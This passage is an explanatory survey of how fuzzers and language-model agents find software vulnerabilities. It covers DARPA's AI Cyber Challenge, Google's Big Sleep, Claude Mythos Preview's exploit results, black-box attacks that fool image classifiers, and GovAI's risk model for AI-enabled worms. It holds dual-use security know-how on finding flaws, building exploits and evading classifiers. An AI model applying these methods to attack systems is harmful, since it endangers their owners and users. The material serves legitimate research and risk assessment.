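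When a project joins OSS-Fuzz, somebody has to write fuzz targets, short programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to a particular part of the software. Code that no target reaches is not tested. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes the case of GStreamer, which many Linux computers use to play video and sound. One researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 targets.

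Even OpenSSL's targets left gaps. Google (2024) reported a vulnerability in OpenSSL that had probably existed for two decades. The existing targets could not have triggered it, however long they ran. A new target written by a language model led to its discovery.

### The rising cost of new discoveries

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) fuzzed almost 300 programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. They found that each additional flaw discovered in a fixed amount of time required multiplying the number of machines, so exponentially more machines found only linearly more flaws. Twice as many machines could, however, find the same flaws again in half the time.

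The researchers estimated the effect of adding machines by dividing the times in their records, as if the machines had shared the work perfectly, rather than by running more machines. The result about finding the same flaws therefore follows from the method. The result about new flaws is more informative, because it also depends on how the discoveries were spread over time. If anything, it is optimistic, because in a preliminary test with 32 fuzzers running in parallel, those that did not share their pools did little better than blackbox fuzzers.

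The repeated-trials formula explains the pattern. If a program has several flaws and each random input has a chance pᵢ of triggering flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n tries is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

Suppose each input a fuzzer tries has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering the easiest flaw, a one in 2,000 chance of triggering the next, one in 4,000 for the one after that, and so on. After n tries, the fuzzer has found most of the flaws whose chance is greater than 1/n and few of the others, so doubling the number of tries adds about one flaw. At 1,000 tries a second, one machine finds about 13 flaws in an hour, and a thousand machines together find about 23.

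Böhme and Falk call this an empirical law because it depends on flaws differing greatly in how hard they are to find. If only one flaw is left, or if all flaws are equally hard to find, the chance of success rises almost in proportion to the number of machines until discovery becomes likely. Most of their evidence concerns coverage and crashes. They could count separate vulnerabilities only in a set of 25 programs that each had a known vulnerability. Progress can also be uneven, as in long runs on the library libxml2, where coverage rose unexpectedly after a period of slower growth.

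Under this law, an attacker gains little by running more machines than a defender who uses the same fuzzer. Suppose a defender runs a hundred times as many machines as before, finds five new flaws and fixes them. An attacker would need another hundredfold increase to find about five more. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and can use a different fuzzer. In response to the study, the researcher Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort of finding a flaw by orders of magnitude.

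### Flaws that coverage does not reveal

Coverage records whether a line of code has run, but some flaws appear only when a particular value reaches that line. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran one function of a web server 1,910 times without a failure. The function divides by zero if one number in the request is exactly 4,312. If the fuzzer had drawn that number at random from 65,536 possibilities each time, it would have had only about a 3% chance of finding the flaw. The coverage record did not direct the fuzzer to keep testing the line, because the line had already run.

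Zalewski gave a harder case, a program that compares 14 characters of its input with a fixed text in one step. There are about 5 × 10^33 possible inputs of that length, and the program runs the same code for every wrong one. Testers can get around such a check by giving the fuzzer a list of likely words or by removing the check from their copy of the program, but both methods require someone to know about the check.

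A well-designed password system deliberately gives no partial feedback. It compares encrypted passwords, so a guess with one wrong letter looks no closer than a random string. The 1988 worm had to guess under these conditions, but it used lists of common words, which people often choose as passwords, so each guess was more likely to succeed than a random one.

Fuzzers also rely on short inputs and quick runs to make so many attempts, so they can miss flaws that need a large input or a long run. GitHub describes a flaw in libxml2 that appears only with more than two gigabytes of input, while AFL's usual limit is one megabyte. Fuzzers often stop each run after a few milliseconds, but another flaw, in a software library for displaying PDF files, took 12 hours to trigger because a counter had to go through all 4.3 billion of its values.

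### Flaws that cause no crash

A search can recognise only the failures its oracle detects. Of the 1988 worm's four ways in, only the overlong line of text could have produced a crash. A fuzzer could have tried the other three forever without detecting a failure, because a crash oracle contains no rules about who should be allowed to do what.

Testers can also detect flaws that may do no visible damage during a test. Tools called sanitizers make a program stop when it reads or writes memory outside its allotted space. Testers can also compare outputs. *afl experiments or please eat your* (2017) describes tests in which a fuzzer ran two libraries for the same calculation on the same input and reported any difference. This exposed mistakes in software for arithmetic with very large numbers, which encryption relies on. In other tests, a library processed the same image several times, and differences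 between the results revealed that some image libraries were leaking data from one website to another.

Each of these oracles relies on a general rule, such as that two correct programs should agree. No such rule exists for many security flaws. For example, if a hospital's website shows a doctor a patient's record, this is a flaw only if the doctor should not have access, which cannot be determined from the output alone.

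A crash oracle can also detect failures that are of little use to an attacker. One study that Shirai and colleagues cite found that 52% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found mainly affected availability, for example by making a program crash or run out of memory. An attacker might use such a bug to shut down a service, but a worm needs a flaw that lets it run its own code or commands.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

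David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. These no-free-lunch theorems seem to suggest that coverage guidance cannot improve on random testing.

A small example shows why the theorems hold. Suppose a program has three possible inputs, and each either crashes it or does not, which gives eight possible patterns of crashes. Any input a fuzzer tries first causes a crash in four of them. If that input does not cause a crash, four patterns remain, and each of the other two inputs causes a crash in two of those. The first result does not help the fuzzer choose its second input, so every order of testing does equally well on average across the eight patterns.

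But this average gives every pattern the same weight, and real programs don't produce all patterns equally often. For four-byte inputs, a list of which ones cause a crash would take 4.3 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. Almost none of the possible lists could come from a program much shorter than that. The programs people write are much shorter, so they have regularities. For example, they tend to read a file from beginning to end and to treat similar files in similar ways. A fuzzer that exploits these regularities can do better than a random search on real software, while doing worse on patterns that no programmer would produce.

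The theorems imply that a fuzzer's advantage depends on assumptions that hold for the programs it tests. AFL's main assumption is that slightly changing an input that reached new code is more likely to reach more new code than trying a random input. This is true of many kinds of software, so AFL's user does not need to know how a particular program works. The theorems also count only the number of different inputs tried, so they give no reason to doubt that a fuzzer that runs ten times as fast will usually find flaws sooner.

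### Whether a fuzzer has a system model

Miller and colleagues found flaws with almost no model of the programs they tested. Their tools had no representation of an editor or a compiler, but the researchers chose which programs to test, how to deliver the characters and what counted as a failure.

Modern fuzzers have much more information. A photograph supplied as a seed already has the image file structure that AFL took six hours to assemble from "hello". A fuzz target includes its author's knowledge of how to call the software. When an oracle compares two libraries, the second library is a working representation of what the first should do, and its output serves as a prediction, so the oracle contains a system model by the definition used here.

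Coverage feedback increases the information the fuzzer gets from each run. In the password example, a try with a one in 256 chance of revealing new code provides about 0.04 bits on average, so a thousand tries are enough to determine the password's 32 bits. If the program checks the whole password at once, each try provides less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, so the fuzzer needs millions of times as many tries.

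By the end, the fuzzer's pool contains a great deal of information about the program, but AFL can't predict what path an untried input will take without running the program. The pool is therefore not a system model as defined earlier, which must predict what an input will do, though one could call it an implicit model. Some fuzzers also estimate which inputs are most worth changing, but these estimates use past results to predict how productive the search will be and don't represent why the program behaves as it does. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* similarly places AFL between blackbox and whitebox methods, because it observes the program's branches but does little analysis of them.

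Whitebox fuzzers do use a model of the system. They translate the conditions in a program's code into equations and solve them to find an input that makes the program take a chosen branch. They can pass the four-byte check without guessing, but the analysis takes much longer than running the program once.

A coverage-guided fuzzer does not need a model of the program because it can run the program itself and observe what each input does. The attacker therefore needs a copy that can run thousands of times a second and crash without consequences. An attacker who can reach the program only over the internet must test inputs more slowly, usually cannot record which code each input runs, and may alert the owner with the first crash.

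Writing an exploit requires more than finding a crash. Morris had to determine where the excess text would end up in the computer's memory and which instructions to put there. Trial and error helps much less with this, because an attempt that is wrong by one byte may crash the program just as random characters would.

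## What learning systems add to the search for flaws

A fuzzer starts with little information about the program it tests and makes up for this by running it thousands of times a second. A learning system can get more out of each try because it can learn from earlier tries on the same program or apply what it learned from other programs, as a language model does when it reads unfamiliar code.

### Learning to choose and write inputs

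Researchers first added learning to the fuzzing loop itself. They tried to improve, for example, how a fuzzer chooses which input in its pool to change next. EcoFuzz, a fuzzer from 2020, treated this as a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds. It changed inputs more often when their changes had recently reached new code, but still tried the others occasionally. The EcoFuzz paper reports that, on 14 programs, the fuzzer found about twice as many paths as AFL with about a third fewer test inputs.

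Learning can also guide which parts of an input a fuzzer changes. In 2019, She and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which branches of a program an input would take. Their fuzzer, NEUZZ, used the network to find the bytes that mattered most and changed those first. They reported three times as much new coverage as other fuzzers in 24 hours. But when Nicolae and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in 2023, ordinary greybox fuzzers almost always did better. Running the program is a strong alternative to predicting its branches, because a run takes about a millisecond and shows exactly which branches the input takes.

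Learning is better suited to writing whole inputs. A compiler rejects nearly all random text, but a language model trained on code can write valid programs to test it with. Fuzz4All, a 2024 fuzzer by Xia and colleagues, uses a language model this way to test compilers and similar software. On average, it covered over a third more code than the best fuzzers people had built for each programming language, and it found 98 bugs.

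### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Language models that read code had their largest public test in August 2025, in the final of a competition run by the American military research agency DARPA. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results. Seven teams entered systems that worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored tasks used real open-source C and Java software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. In an earlier DARPA contest, from 2014 to 2016, systems attacked and defended simplified programs on what *ATLANTIS* (2025) calls a contrived computer architecture.

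A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and more points for a patch. Six of the seven systems used language models to help their fuzzers, usually by having the model write a short program that generated inputs. Five also had a model read the code, suggest where a flaw might be and try to write an input that triggered it.

To measure what this added, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on the parts of the software that contained planted flaws. They gave each part 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the test three times.

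| Language | Planted flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the teams | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The teams' systems helped most with Java, where many flaws could be triggered only by a correctly structured input, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF file. Of the 22 flaws that only the teams found, 15 were in tasks that pointed the system to a recent change in the code. Two teams had conventional fuzzers that steer towards chosen lines of code, but they found no flaws in these tasks that the other teams missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore credit the language models for the 15 finds.

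The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the teams had larger budgets and had made other improvements to their fuzzers. But three of the systems consisted mostly of ordinary fuzzing plus language models, and all three found several flaws that plain fuzzing had missed. Plain fuzzing also had one advantage, because the researchers ran it only where they knew there was a flaw.

The final scores are weaker evidence of the value of learning. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working while others broke down. One project took up about a terabyte of disk space when compiled, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have placed in the top three if they had run reliably throughout.

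DARPA's percentages for the final depend on which total is used. DARPA reports that the teams found 86% of the planted flaws (54 of 63), while the slides of its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* give 77% because they divide the same 54 by 70 known flaws. DARPA also says the patches covered 68% of the flaws identified. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* gives the number of patched flaws as 43, which is 68% of all 63 planted flaws but 80% of the 54 found.

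The often-quoted cost of about $152 is for one successful task, such as a proof or a patch by one team. At that rate, the total spending of $359,000 covers about 2,400 successes, which must include many repeats because the teams found only 72 flaws. Of these, 54 were planted and 18, by DARPA's count at the time, were real flaws that nobody had planted. The spending comes to about $5,000 per flaw, although the money also paid for patches and for seven teams to search the same code. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 more in other open-source software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

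### Judging whether a result is real

Anyone can confirm a crash that a fuzzer reports by running the input again. A flaw that a model proposes after reading code has to be checked another way, and the competition included a small test of this. The organisers sent out 13 security alerts, of which eight were genuine. Two teams that relied on a language model's judgement classified ten and nine correctly, a slight improvement on the eight they would have got by calling every alert genuine. But teams that accepted an alert only when they had a matching crash had no way to reject the five false ones.

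Confirming that a patch is correct is harder than confirming a crash. Zhang and colleagues had two simple agents write patches, which then had to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's own tests. Human experts judged 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some of the wrong patches left the cause of the crash in place, and others changed what the program did. The two highest-scoring teams did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

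### Big Sleep

Google's Big Sleep is an agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities by reading code and testing its guesses. Google's *A summer of security* (2025) dates the agent's first real discovery to November 2024. The flaw was in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers. TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats* reports that the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then fuzzed the same code for 150 processor-hours and did not find the flaw.

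Google's AI agent Big Sleep had reported 20 vulnerabilities by August 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Google's AI Agent 'Big Sleep' Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* lists the video library FFmpeg and the image program ImageMagick among the affected software. That summer, Google Cloud announced that the agent had also identified a SQLite vulnerability that only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google's analysts had first gathered intelligence on the attackers. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company refused to give details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agent contributed to the discovery beyond what the intelligence provided.

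### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe running the model as an agent on an isolated machine, giving it a program and its source code, and asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported a vulnerability or concluded that it had found nothing.

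The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. They then ran many such agents at once, beginning with the highest-rated files, and gave each a different file to start from so that the agents would not all report the same flaw. Another copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine over a network. It involved a missing check, normally harmless, and a line of code that would run only if one number was both below a lower limit and above a higher one, which seemed impossible. OpenBSD's method of comparing these numbers gives wrong results when they are extremely far apart, and the missing check let an outsider send a number far enough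 from the limits to pass both tests.

The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search therefore cost closer to $20,000, though that sum also paid for the other findings.

A learning system found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which people had already fuzzed with millions of videos, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. The program fails if a single frame has 65,536 sections, because the last section's number is the one the program reserves to mean "no section". Real videos have only a handful of sections per frame. A coverage-guided fuzzer favors inputs that make the program run new code, but the program runs the same code for eleven sections as for ten, so the fuzzer has no signal to guide it toward 65,536.

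Anthropic's (2026) list of published findings also includes flaws that cause no crash, such as one in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let outsiders act as administrators without logging in. Training on a lot of software can give a model some of the rules that a crash oracle lacks, such as the rule that a login check should keep strangers out.

### False alarms and exaggerated severity

Carlini and colleagues focused on flaws that corrupt memory, partly because sanitizers can confirm them automatically. The makers of the Firefox browser had received 112 reports of such flaws from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

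Without an automatic check, the results are good but less clear-cut. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes already reported flaws and flaws that the developers do not intend to fix. The programme also prioritises the most serious findings, so the rate may differ among the more than 31,000 unreviewed ones.

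Some developers had a worse experience. Mythos Preview produced five findings for curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Garrity, who works for a security company, also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings from its public ledger, more than the 202 it listed as fixed. The 245 were not necessarily all false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it duplicates a known issue or when someone edits its details.

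Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both the model and the software's developers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. In an earlier set of 198 reports, Carlini and colleagues' reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating 89% of the time. But by May, reviewers had confirmed only 62.4% of a larger set of high and critical ratings, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Developers know how people use their software and whether an outsider can reach the faulty part, which a model reading one file may misjudge.

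### From a known flaw to a working exploit

None of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail as discoveries gave an attacker control of a machine. The OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash the machine, they thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and the model could not build a working exploit for a third. But the model did write an exploit for a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an outsider take full control of a machine over the network. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and researchers have built separate tests for them.

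*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a step between the two, using 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In the usual version, an agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The best systems managed this about 20% of the time when the benchmark appeared in June 2025. Mythos Preview reached 83% in April 2026, and depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that several companies now claim more than 90%.

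Small differences between the top scores mean little, because some descriptions are too vague and some correct answers trigger a different flaw from the intended one. The task also starts from a known flaw, although Wang and colleagues did find 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities during their work. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), requires an agent to discover a flaw, prove it and patch it. Vals AI also reports costs for *CyberBench* (2026), another recent test of finding and patching flaws. On 5 November 2026, the leading model scored 80% at $3.66 per task and GPT-6 Sol scored 78% at $1.34.

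*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two benchmarks. ExploitGym has 898 known vulnerabilities. An agent has two hours to turn each one into an exploit that runs code the attacker chooses, with some of the usual defences switched off. ExploitBench has 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The defences stay on, and each model gets several tries.

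| Test | What the model must do | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a described flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym | Run its own code through the flaw | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| ExploitBench | Run its own code despite the defences | 0% | 51% |

The CyberGym figures come from *Section 3*, a transcript of part of Anthropic's report on the model. The two models were fairly close at triggering flaws but far apart at exploiting them. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview gained control in another 69 cases through a flaw other than the one it was given. Anthropic has since released stronger models and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

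### More attempts or a stronger model

Newer models have usually arrived together with more money for searching, so it is hard to tell which of the two led to the discoveries. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 organisations published high and critical vulnerabilities at 262% above the 2025 level in May 2026, after Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain.

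In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier flatly denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The same site's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the start-up AISLE, whose system found all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, months before Mythos Preview appeared. AISLE also claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already picked out the code that contains it, but a cheap model could examine much more code for the same money.

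In one test, Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it produced. Opus 4.6, the older model, caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Opus 4.6 might have matched that number with two or three runs per entry point if each run were independent, but it would probably have needed more because repeated runs tend to find the same easy flaws.

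Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Opus 4.6 might still have succeeded with more attempts, because a model that fails in all of 7,000 runs could have a true success rate of up to about one in 2,300, compared with Mythos Preview's one in 700. A test on Firefox suggests a larger gap. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment.

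A fuller study would give several models one, ten and a hundred attempts at the same undiscovered flaws. Brown and colleagues did something similar in 2024 with ordinary bug fixing. A model that fixed 16% of a set of real bugs in one try produced at least one correct fix for 56% of them in 250 tries. The best system of the time fixed 43% in a single try. More attempts can therefore make up for a weaker model if a test can identify the right answer. For vulnerabilities, this is easiest when a crash confirms the flaw.

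### Whether these systems have a system model

An agent that reads code predicts what an input will do without running the program. To find the OpenBSD flaw, for example, Mythos Preview had to work out that two comparisons would both give the wrong answer for a number that no real computer would send. AFL cannot make such predictions, so it has no system model.

In the competition, the organisers planted the same mistake in five places in one large function of a networking program. Three teams' systems patched some of these flaws without an input that triggered them, because they had recognised the repeated mistake and corrected all the copies together. A fuzzer that had crashed the program in one place would have had no information about the other four.

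These system models are incomplete and often wrong. Two of the flaws that every team missed required an input that had gone through several steps of scrambling or encryption, and the models made small mistakes at each step that added up. Most runs on a well-tested program also find nothing serious. A search can still work despite many wrong guesses if an automatic check rejects them with little computation.

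The small number of attempts suggests that the model is more than a better source of random inputs. The crash oracle removes bad predictions, but the search still needs a source of good ones. A fuzzer makes a thousand tries in a second, whereas the whole search of OpenBSD consisted of a thousand runs. Each run includes many smaller experiments, but far too few to reach such a flaw by chance.

Researchers could measure directly how good these predictions are by having a model forecast what a program will do with each of many inputs before anyone runs it. They could also stop the agent from running the program during the search and count how many of the same flaws it still finds.

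### A flaw that causes no crash

HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from a particular sender. It was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers and was not yet in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK after experts had examined it for two years.

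Random inputs could not have revealed this weakness, a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. The weakness is present even in a program that implements HAWK correctly, so there is no coding mistake to trigger. A forged signature with one wrong bit fails in the same way as random noise, so the search would get no sign that it was close. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they did not know whether that was possible.

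The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several agents read the published research, reasoned about the mathematics and ran calculations to test their ideas. One agent dismissed the key idea as unworkable, but a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. A researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but not in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

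The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, this cuts the time from 585 years to under five minutes. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to provide the intended security. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

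This search had an oracle only for the finished attack, since anyone can create a secret key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Until the attack was complete, the agents had to judge for themselves which ideas were promising. Anthropic's other main result had no such test. Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method, but even this attack requires far too much computation to run. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

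### Classifiers as targets

Attackers can also search for flaws in learning systems themselves. A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by the object they show. People have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a human, can make an accurate classifier misclassify it. This weakness counts as a vulnerability under the broad definition, even though the classifier's code contains no mistake that a programmer could point to.

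An attacker does not need the classifier's weights to find such changes. If a service returns a label and its confidence for each image, such as "cat, 93%", a search can make a small random change to the image and submit it again. If the confidence in "cat" falls, the search keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it tries a different one. The same procedure can guess a password whose bytes a program checks one at a time, using coverage instead of confidence. Guo and colleagues tested a search of this kind on a standard image classifier in 2019. It succeeded on more than 97% of the images, with fewer than 2,000 queries per image on average.

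If the service returns only the label, small changes to the cat image usually don't change its answer. The search can instead start with an image that the classifier already labels as something else and move it towards the cat in small steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The image gradually comes to look like the cat to a person, but the classifier still mislabels it. This usually takes more queries because each answer contains less information.

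An attacker who can try more variants is generally more likely to find one that works, though each further try tends to improve the chance by less. The oracle here must check that the label is wrong and that the image still shows a cat. A limit on how much the image may change usually replaces the second check, so that no person has to look at every variant.

The search needs no model of the system, only many answers from the same classifier. The classifier's owner can make the search harder by returning labels without confidence scores, limiting the number of queries, or watching for long series of nearly identical images. Retraining the classifier on the images that fooled it helps against similar ones, but it is not like patching a single faulty line of code, because a new search can often find other images that fool the retrained classifier.

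## Whether automated discovery removes the main limit on worms

Language models can now find flaws and turn some of them into exploits, work that used to take skilled people months. A worm's author can reuse old code for scanning and copying, but needs a way in that still works on many machines. A larger supply of exploits could therefore mean more worms. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study by Halstead and Righetti (2026) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how much more damage worms would do in that case.

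### GovAI's argument

The study covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines and cannot rewrite themselves after release. Its argument has three premises:

1. Worms that cause billions of dollars of damage need an "elite exploit". Such an exploit works without any action by the user, lets the attacker run any code from a distance with at least an administrator's powers, and affects software on more than ten million systems.
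2. Making an elite exploit is much harder than all the other steps in building such a worm.
3. Many people would release a destructive worm if they could.

If these claims are true, AI that can write elite-level exploits would greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and some of them would do it.

The first premise rests on how each feature helps a worm. A worm that needs someone to open an attachment spreads more slowly than one that needs no human action, and defenders can warn people not to open it. Administrator privileges let a worm destroy backups as well as ordinary files, and targeting widely used software gives it more machines to infect.

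Prices support the second premise. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while criminals sell a payload that encrypts or wipes files for about $1,000. If thousands of individual hackers could make elite exploits, competition would soon bring the price down. Building an attack has also become harder, because an attacker now usually has to chain three or four exploits to do what one could do in 2017.

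As evidence for the third premise, Halstead and Righetti cite the years from 1998 to 2005, when individuals regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, and they count only two major worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya.

They are less sure that a worm needs elite exploits. They accept that one might do as much harm by combining weaker exploits, relying on users' actions or changing its methods after release, but they leave these possibilities to other studies.

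### WannaCry and NotPetya

Both worms used an exploit called EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed by 2012. Its analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw in Windows file-sharing software and writing the code to exploit it. The agency used EternalBlue for espionage for at least five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

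North Korean hackers released WannaCry on 12 May. It infected about 230,000 machines in seven hours, and then a researcher stopped most of the damage by accident. Before encrypting files, each copy checked whether a gibberish web address was in use, and stopped if it was. The researcher noticed the address and registered it for a small fee. Nobody outside the group knows why the worm contained this "kill switch".

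NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian hackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian companies used, and sent out the worm through the software. NotPetya spread only within networks, but it reached foreign companies, such as the shipping company Maersk, through their offices in Ukraine.

Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and think worse versions could have caused about $100 billion. WannaCry was doubling every 1.2 hours, so eight more hours at that rate would have taken it to 24 million machines. They call this calculation too simple, because growth would have slowed as the worm ran out of targets and owners disconnected their machines. For an upper limit, they rely more on scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, which range from $85 billion to $193 billion.

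After years without a major destructive worm, two appeared within three months of the leak of EternalBlue, an elite exploit. This is good evidence that exploits had been scarce. But Russia may already have had its own exploits and preferred not to waste them on a worm. It lost nothing by using up EternalBlue, because computer owners were already installing the patch. In that case, the leak let Russia attack without sacrificing an exploit of its own, but didn't give it a new ability.

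In this experiment, anyone could download EternalBlue, yet no individual or criminal group built a worm as destructive as these two. The unknown author of another worm, EternalRocks, built it with seven of the leaked tools but gave it no destructive payload and soon shut it down. Either the remaining steps in building a destructive worm were too hard to finish before most owners had patched their systems, or fewer people wanted to do such damage than the third premise suggests.

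NotPetya also fits the first premise poorly. It could enter patched machines too, by collecting passwords from the memory of infected machines and logging in with them. The most destructive worm on record therefore got much of its reach from a compromised supplier and stolen passwords.

### The estimated rise in damage

GovAI's model multiplies three quantities for each class of attacker: the chance that a member of the class can build such a worm within a year, the chance that at least one member would want to release it, and the damage it would do. If pᵢ is the product of the first two for class i, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

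1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

These are Halstead and Righetti's own estimates of ability, assuming no further progress in AI:

| Attacker | Can make an elite exploit | Can do all the other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% |
| Team of ten | 6% | 33% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 33% | about 100% |
| Leading state | 95% | about 100% |

They think each of the two classes of state has a chance of a few per cent a year of wanting to launch such a worm. At 3% for each, p is 0.0099 for the smaller states and 0.0285 for the leading ones, which gives a 3.8% chance of an attack each year. If an attack cost $50 billion, the expected damage would be about $1.9 billion a year.

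The study then assumes that AI enables a quarter of individual professionals to make elite exploits with three months of full-time work, and that anyone can download the AI model, which refuses no requests. Under these assumptions, the study's estimate of the expected damage from the first major worm rises by $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. The medians for 2026 were:

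| | Without the new ability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The survey was small. Twenty-one people answered the first round in the summer of 2025, and 17 answered the second, including only four experts. Halstead and Righetti, who chose the experts partly because they were easy to reach, describe the results as a guide to orders of magnitude and reject some of them. They find a starting point of $10 billion to $15 billion a year implausible because WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion in 17 years, or less than $1 billion a year.

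Respondents agreed that elite exploits are the main obstacle, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all of them had received a 16-page version of the study, which left out its probability estimates but explained the threat. Their agreement is also hard to reconcile with their other answers. The median expert in the second round gave individual professionals practically no chance of completing the other steps. If that is right, a ready-made exploit alone would not help them. Perhaps respondents assumed that an AI able to write elite exploits would also help with the rest of the worm, which Halstead and Righetti consider likely.

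Another difficulty is that the model treats all members of a class as equally able. The 8% for individual professionals could mean that 8% of them can do the other steps, or that there is an 8% chance that all of them can. Respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers. On the first reading, if a quarter of them could make elite exploits and the two skills were independent, at least 200 people could build the whole worm. On the second, there is a 92% chance that nobody in the class could. Halstead and Righetti say they should probably have included the number of attackers as a separate quantity. Doing so could raise the estimates considerably, because only one capable person has to be willing.

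### Models released since the survey

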